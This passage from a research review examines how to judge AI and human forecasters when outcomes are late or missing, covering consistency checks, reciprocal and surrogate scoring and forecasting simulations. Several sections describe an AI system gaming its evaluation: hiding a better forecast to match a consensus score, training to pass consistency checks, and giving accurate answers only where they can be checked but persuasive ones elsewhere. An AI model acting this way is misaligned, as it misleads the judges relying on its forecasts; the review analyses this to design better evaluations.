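Their system therefore reads the reasons. For each question, a language model writes related ones, and GPT-5.1 searches for news, forecasts each of them and explains its answers. A smaller model then reads the whole group, about seven questions on average, and produces new forecasts. The researchers trained this smaller model to get good Brier scores, avoid contradictions and stay close to the original forecasts, with about equal weight on each. They tested it on ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026, after both models' training. They also tried several alternatives:

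| Forecasts | Brier score | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1's original forecasts | 0.1517 | – |
| Full system | 0.1375 | −86% |
| Trained without a penalty for contradictions | 0.1370 | −52% |
| Trained on ten runs of one question instead of related questions | 0.1382 | −58% |
| Trained without the written reasons | 0.1476 | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | 0.1417 | −42% |
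| Smallest correction that removes every contradiction | 0.1474 | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to remove every contradiction | 0.1577 | −100% |

The last column covers opposites and sets of outcomes where exactly one must happen. The full system also reduced violations of the consequence rule by 83%.

The full system improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed most of the contradictions, but greater consistency doesn't seem to have caused the improvement in accuracy. The system was just as accurate without the penalty for contradictions, and about as accurate when it saw no related questions. Without the written reasons, it lost most of the improvement in accuracy, even though its forecasts were almost as consistent.

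The smallest correction improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. One likely reason is that GPT-5.1 forecast the opposite questions less accurately (Brier score 0.176) than the originals (0.152), even though an event and its opposite are equally hard to predict. An automatic correction weights both forecasts equally, so it mixes worse forecasts into better ones.

The size of these gains is uncertain. Many of the 1,587 test questions were about the same thing on different dates, but the significance tests treated them as independent. The searches also relied on a date filter, which may have leaked some outcomes. But these problems affected all the versions, so they are less likely to explain why the written reasons mattered more than the consistency penalty.

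Learning to forecast accurately can also make a model more consistent. The version without a penalty for contradictions still removed about half of them. Andrews cites a similar result from Chandak and colleagues (2025), whose model contradicted itself less after they rewarded it for accurate forecasts, although they hadn't trained it for consistency. Fewer contradictions may therefore be a sign of better forecasting when nobody has tried to reduce them. They are weaker evidence once a developer has trained a system to pass the checks, so a judge should keep some checks secret.

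The last row of the table shows that telling GPT-5.1 to remove every contradiction made its forecasts perfectly consistent but made its Brier score 4% worse. A judge who looked only for contradictions would have preferred these forecasts to the more accurate originals.

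## Questions that resolve too late or never

A judge can check forecasts about 2050 for contradictions, but consistent forecasts may still be wrong, and the outcomes will come too late to show whether they are. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes questions that resolve too late, questions about what a policy will cause, and questions where the event itself would make the score worthless. For example, if a firm promises to pay a forecaster next quarter for accuracy about its own bankruptcy, the forecaster has every reason to say 0%, because a bankrupt firm won't pay. Forecasts of global catastrophe have the same problem.

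Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked for a ready-made track record in forecasts from decades ago, but found many of them too vague to judge. Judging others required information that is no longer available. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, which summarises the study, adds that the forecasters rarely gave probabilities.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

If outcomes are missing, a judge can reward people for agreeing with one another, but this encourages them to hide what only they know. Lehmann gives the example of two people who are paid if they give a picture the same label. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to be paid for writing "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species.

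Reciprocal scoring is meant to make the accurate answer the one people agree on. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with good records and split them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person's prize depends on how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

They explain the incentive with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. All three could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they settle on an answer, nobody gains by changing it alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and believe that careful work leads everyone to the same answer, they can win only by doing the work too. The method therefore depends on some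 forecasters being known to work honestly, on careful forecasters reaching similar answers, and on nobody colluding.

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would resolve within a month, such as numbers of COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on the outcomes and another for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters. The third knew that nobody would score its forecasts. These are the groups' median errors on a standardised scale, where lower is better:

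| Group | Error of central estimate | Error of full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring against outcomes on the first measure and slightly but significantly worse on the second. Both did better than no scoring.

In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how 13 US policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. But agreement didn't guarantee accuracy. The median forecast for US deaths in 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000. Later research supported the forecasters' view that banning gatherings of more than 50 people would do little, but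 only weakly supported their ranking of a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy. In an anonymous survey, 7 of the 19 respondents admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though usually not by much.

### When the forecaster is better than its reference group

Reciprocal scoring, like any score for closeness to the consensus, penalises a forecaster for improving on the consensus. Suppose the human median for an event is 60%, and an AI system correctly gives 90%. The system gets a penalty of 0.09, the squared difference, while someone who copies the median gets a perfect 0. Yet the system's expected Brier score is 0.09 and the copier's is 0.18, where lower is better. A system optimising for reciprocal score would therefore report 60%, and the judge would never see its better forecast.

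Karger and colleagues recognise that private information causes this problem, and suggest using large teams. If a forecaster has read an obscure foreign article, and each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The forecaster should therefore use the article. This works for facts that people can find, but adding people doesn't help if the system reached 90% through better judgement that nobody on the other team has. The paper's experiment doesn't cover this case, since the superforecasters in the reference panel were better than the people being scored.

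Using several equally able forecasters as the reference group could fix the method. Five systems as good as the first, with the same information, should all forecast 90%. The median is then 90%, so the first system gets 0 and the copier gets 0.09. But if only two of the five are such systems and the other three are people who forecast 60%, the median is still 60%. A system that thinks the median is equally likely to be 60% or 90% does best by reporting 75%, even though it believes 90% and the people believe 60%.

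The able forecasters also have to make different mistakes. AI systems trained on similar text may all be overconfident about the same event, and reciprocal scoring would reward them for it. They could also settle on the human median, which is easy for all of them to guess. The judge therefore needs evidence from other questions with known outcomes that the reference group is accurate and that its members don't share the same errors.

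### Scores that allow for a mistaken crowd

The proxy scores that Witkowski and colleagues proposed in 2017 measure how close a forecast is to the crowd's combined forecast, so they have the weakness described above. They can still encourage effort. Lehmann cites an experiment on unlikely events in which incentives based on proxy scores improved people's accuracy over no incentive about as much as incentives based on the Brier score did.

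Surrogate scoring, which Liu, Wang and Chen introduced in 2020, corrects for the crowd's mistakes. It treats the crowd's yes-or-no verdict as an unreliable record of the outcome. If the verdict is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, whatever the outcome, and the verdict is "yes", a forecast's score is

((1 − *e*) × its score for "yes" − *e* × its score for "no") / (1 − 2*e*)

The formula for a "no" verdict swaps the two scores. With *e* at 20%, a forecast of 90% gets a corrected Brier score of −0.26 if the crowd says "yes" and 1.08 if it says "no". If the event happens, the crowd says "yes" 80% of the time, so the corrected score averages 0.8 × (−0.26) + 0.2 × 1.08, which is 0.01 when calculated from the unrounded scores. The forecast would get the same Brier score from the true outcome, so a forecaster has no reason to copy the crowd.

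The correction requires the crowd to be equally reliable on all the questions, but a superhuman forecaster may gain most of its advantage where the crowd is least reliable. Suppose that on some questions the crowd says "yes" 60% of the time whether or not the event happens, but the judge still assumes a 20% error rate. A forecast of 90% then gets an average score of 0.28 and a forecast of 60% gets 0.23 (lower is better), so the copier again scores better, even if 90% is right. The judge also has to estimate the error rate without outcomes, from how often other forecasters agree, and this method requires their mistakes to be independent.

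The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, can score a minority's answer above the majority's. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of a group say an event's chance is above 75%, but people typically predicted that only 15% would. Those who said "above" get ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, and the rest get ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions of these shares.

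The method rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do. Prelec's proof assumes a large group whose members started with the same beliefs and expect everyone else to answer honestly. Karger and colleagues cite evidence that the method makes people more honest in online surveys. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, picking the "surprisingly popular" answer also improves accuracy on questions where the obvious answer is wrong. But an honest mistake can be surprisingly popular too, and the method does little to help a superhuman forecaster if almost nobody else shares its view.

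Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and concluded that the evidence is still too weak to recommend using them in science, policy or business. Most are hard to explain to the people whose honesty they are supposed to encourage.

### Signs of skill that need no outcomes

Some psychological tests predict who will forecast well. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) developed a method that picks each person's next test based on their earlier results. The tests include completing number series, reading graphs and revising probabilities on new evidence. In a second study of more than 1,000 people, scores were closely related to forecasting accuracy. The tests could help a judge assemble a good reference group quickly, but the relationship was measured among people and may not hold for AI systems, since a system may complete every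 number series and still forecast elections badly.

A forecaster's revisions can also reveal errors before a question resolves. If forecasts reflect the evidence properly, their squared changes should on average add up to the reduction in uncertainty, measured by *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose a forecaster switches between 40% and 60% every month for a year on a question about 2050. The 12 squared changes add up to 0.48, but uncertainty stays at 0.24. On one question this could be chance, but the same pattern across many questions would show that the forecaster overreacts to news. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that most participants in the Good Judgment Project changed their forecasts too much by this kind of measure. The test can't detect bad forecasts that never change.

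### From short questions to long ones

The best direct evidence on long-range accuracy comes from predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored these forecasts of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell with time, and it fell faster on topics where expertise had given no advantage in the short run.

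This gives a judge some reason to trust a forecaster's longer-range forecasts on subjects where it already has a clear short-term lead. But Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a realistic chance of doing well, and they acknowledge small samples, a flawed probability scale and rushed forecasts. The result also depends on which events happened to occur. The experts' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb by 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war.

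Superforecasters' records don't settle the matter, because the Good Judgment Project asked questions that resolved soon and concerned events its organisers thought had a 10% to 90% chance. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), by the researchers behind the project, points out both limits and says that nobody had tested whether the project's methods could produce teams able to forecast rare disasters.

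Small errors about rare events can become large over long periods. If a disaster has a 1% chance each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At 2% a year, it is 87%. A judge would need about 3,100 independent one-year questions to show that 1% is a better forecast than 2%, by the sample-size formula for the Brier score. Two forecasters with almost equal short-term scores could differ by 24 percentage points on the chance of a disaster within a century.

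The judge can get evidence sooner by asking about intermediate events. Suppose a forecaster gives a country a 30% chance of expelling nuclear inspectors within two years, and puts the chance that the country has a bomb by 2050 at 50% if it expels them and 10% if it doesn't. The overall forecast is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%. The judge can score the forecast about the inspectors within two years. Over many such questions, the judge can learn whether the forecaster understands the early steps, but can't test the 50% and 10% forecasts until 2050.

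A judge should also compare the forecaster's lead over people at one month, one year and two years. If the lead is disappearing by two years, it would be unwise to assume one at 25 years. A steady lead would be encouraging, but wouldn't rule out a later decline. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that better forecasts would be very valuable even if the improvement were limited to the next one to five years.

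### Conditional forecasts and experiments

A forecast that depends on a policy may describe a correlation instead of the policy's effect. For example, governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. That is a better question, but nobody can observe what happens both with and without the policy.

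A randomised experiment can come close to resolving a question about a policy's effect. If a government introduces a policy in 100 towns chosen at random from 200, the difference between the two groups estimates its average effect, and the judge can score forecasts of that difference. A record on many experiments would be good evidence of skill at predicting effects, at least for policies that someone can test this way. Forecasts of a war's effects can't be tested this way because nobody can assign wars at random.

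The judge doesn't have to test every policy. Lehmann points out that a proper score still encourages honesty as long as there is some chance that the judge will use it. In Lehmann's example, forecasters predict whether each of ten studies would replicate, though researchers may repeat only one. A foundation could likewise collect forecasts for 100 programmes and choose ten at random to try.

The choice must be random because forecasters can otherwise influence which forecasts get tested. Suppose programme A has a 50% chance of success and programme B has 5%, and the foundation will try whichever looks better. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25, because the foundation will choose A. By saying that A has no chance, the forecaster can get the foundation to choose B, whose failure is easy to predict, and expect 0.0475. The foundation can remove this incentive by giving each programme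 a known chance of selection and dividing the score by that chance. For example, if it tries the worse-looking programme 10% of the time, that programme's score is multiplied by ten when it is selected. This method makes the results noisier.

Forecasters may also care about the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules meant to keep such forecasters honest. It also cites work on experts who can act to change the outcome after forecasting it.

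### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can change the outcome even if the forecaster does nothing more. Suppose a region has an 80% chance of famine, and publishing this forecast brings enough aid to cut the chance to 30%. The forecast was right about what would have happened without the warning, but its expected Brier score is now 0.46, compared with 0.21 for a forecast of 30%. But publishing a forecast of 30% would have brought less aid.

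A forecast somewhere in between may stay right after it is published. If each extra percentage point in the forecast brings enough aid to lower the chance by 0.625 points, that forecast is about 49%. A forecaster scored on outcomes would publish 49%, although the people sending aid would probably rather know that the chance without aid was 80%.

More than one forecast can also make itself correct. If depositors trust a forecaster completely, a forecast of a 5% chance of a bank run might keep them calm and make the true probability 5%, while a forecast of 95% might start a panic and make it 95%. Both forecasts have the same expected Brier score, so a forecaster scored only on accuracy has no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank.

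The judge can test ordinary predictive skill by keeping forecasts secret until the outcome is known. If the forecasts have to be published to be useful, the judge could publish a random half and score only the unpublished half. That would show how well the forecaster predicts events it doesn't influence, but not how well it predicts people's reactions to its forecasts.

### Simulated worlds

In a simulation, a tester can find the true probability of an event by replaying history many times. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, ran three computer simulations up to a chosen point, wrote a text report on each world and asked 24 AI models what would happen next. They then continued each world about 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a city had a plane crash in 30 of the 1,000 runs, the true probability was about 3%. The tester can therefore measure the squared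 distance between a forecast and the true probability directly, without needing hundreds of questions to average out luck.

Games can also test forecasts of rare events. In a city-building game, the models answered 940 questions about events with at most a 5% chance of happening. The average chance was 1.5%, but every model overestimated it, with average forecasts ranging from 5% to 30%. The models did better on less extreme questions about the same cities, where 17 of the 24 beat a forecast based on how often the same things happened in other cities.

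Testers can also copy a saved world, change one thing and run both versions. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) changed a civilisation's government or gave it 500 gold in the strategy game Freeciv. In the later study, models forecast how many people would become infected in a simulated epidemic if some received a vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Without vaccination, only 7 of 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used just the information in the report.

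The models had more trouble judging the size of an effect than its direction. When Lee and colleagues told them a new fact about a Freeciv game that changed the right probability by more than five points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved them too far or not far enough so often that their scores didn't improve on average. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark based on Freeciv, found the same weakness in most of the 11 models tested.

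It is less clear how much of this applies to the real world. Models' rankings in the simulations correlated at 0.90 with their rankings on Metaculus's FutureEval and 0.86 with those on Prophet Arena, but only 0.37 with those on ForecastBench. General ability explains part of this agreement. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for it, the correlations fell to 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and all three were too uncertain to rule out zero.

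The tendency to set 75th percentiles too low did carry over from the simulation to real data. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile about a quarter of the time. They did so 56% of the time when models forecast 150 turns ahead in Freeciv, and 82% of the time at 20 weeks on historical US measles data. Judges can therefore use a simulation to identify a fault to look for in real forecasts.

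Simulations haven't yet shown that any model is superhuman, because they lack a strong human standard to compare models with. In the earlier study, ten people were given 24 questions, and their average forecast did little better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. Comparing forecasts with the true probability is also too strict, because the simulation continues from the complete state of the world and the forecaster sees only a report. Real politicians can also do new things that a game's fixed rules don't allow.

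Alexander argues that the difference between a forecaster's ordinary and causal forecasts may be similar in games and in reality, even though reality is harder. This is plausible but untested. Alexander also reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had found, about a year earlier, that AI models were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. In November 2026, the experts Alexander consulted still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

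### A forecaster that knows which answers can be checked

All these extrapolations assume that a forecaster works the same way whether or not anyone can check the answer. But a forecaster can often tell from the question whether it will resolve soon, so a system could be accurate about next month's inflation and inaccurate about events in 2060.

A system may learn to make accurate forecasts about next month but merely persuasive ones about 2060, without any intention to deceive. This could happen if developers train it on short-term questions by rewarding good Brier scores, and on long-term questions by rewarding answers that people find convincing. Its short-term record could be superhuman and still give no sign of the problem.

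People, too, forecast less accurately when nobody will check their forecasts. In Karger and colleagues' experiment, the unscored group was less accurate than the other groups on the same questions. Reciprocal scoring removed much of that gap, probably because it gave people a reason to try. It would not help with a system that had learned to predict what people believe, because the method rewards those predictions.

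When questions take effort to check, choosing which ones to check at random works well. Suppose the judge collects 1,000 forecasts about possible experiments and then picks 55 of the experiments at random to carry out. The forecaster can't predict which 55 will be picked, so it can't do well on only those, and its results on them are a fair sample of its results on all 1,000. By the earlier formula, 55 independent yes-or-no questions are about enough to distinguish a forecaster who rightly says 80% from one who has fallen back on 50%, but far too few to detect a small decline in forecast quality.

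Random selection can't make a question about 2060 resolve sooner. A tester could instead train a model only on text written before 1990 and ask it about the following 35 years. The last of those years would be about as far from the model's training data as 2060 is from a current system's, but the tester would already have the answers. A collapse in accuracy beyond the range of questions used in training would support the objection, while a gradual decline would be some evidence against it. However, the tester would have to keep later information out, and a model trained on so much less text might behave differently from the system the judge wants to use.

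Asking an uncheckable question in different ways can catch some errors but misses many. *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) tested four AI systems on 1,000 tiny worlds whose probabilities could be calculated exactly. In one case, the right probability was 69%, and a system said 84% when asked one way and 97% when asked another. The 13-point gap means the two answers must be wrong by at least 6.5 points on average, but their average error was 21 points. Across the four systems, such disagreements revealed between 11% and 52% of the average error. This method would detect no error in a forecaster that gave the same wrong answer about 2060 however the question was asked.

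The objection also applies to superforecasters, who earned their records on questions that mostly resolved within about a year. A judge who rejects an AI system's forecast for 2060 for this reason can't assume that a human's forecast is better. But an AI system may have been trained one way on questions that resolve and another way on questions that don't, which isn't usually true of people. A judge should ask the system's developers whether this happened.
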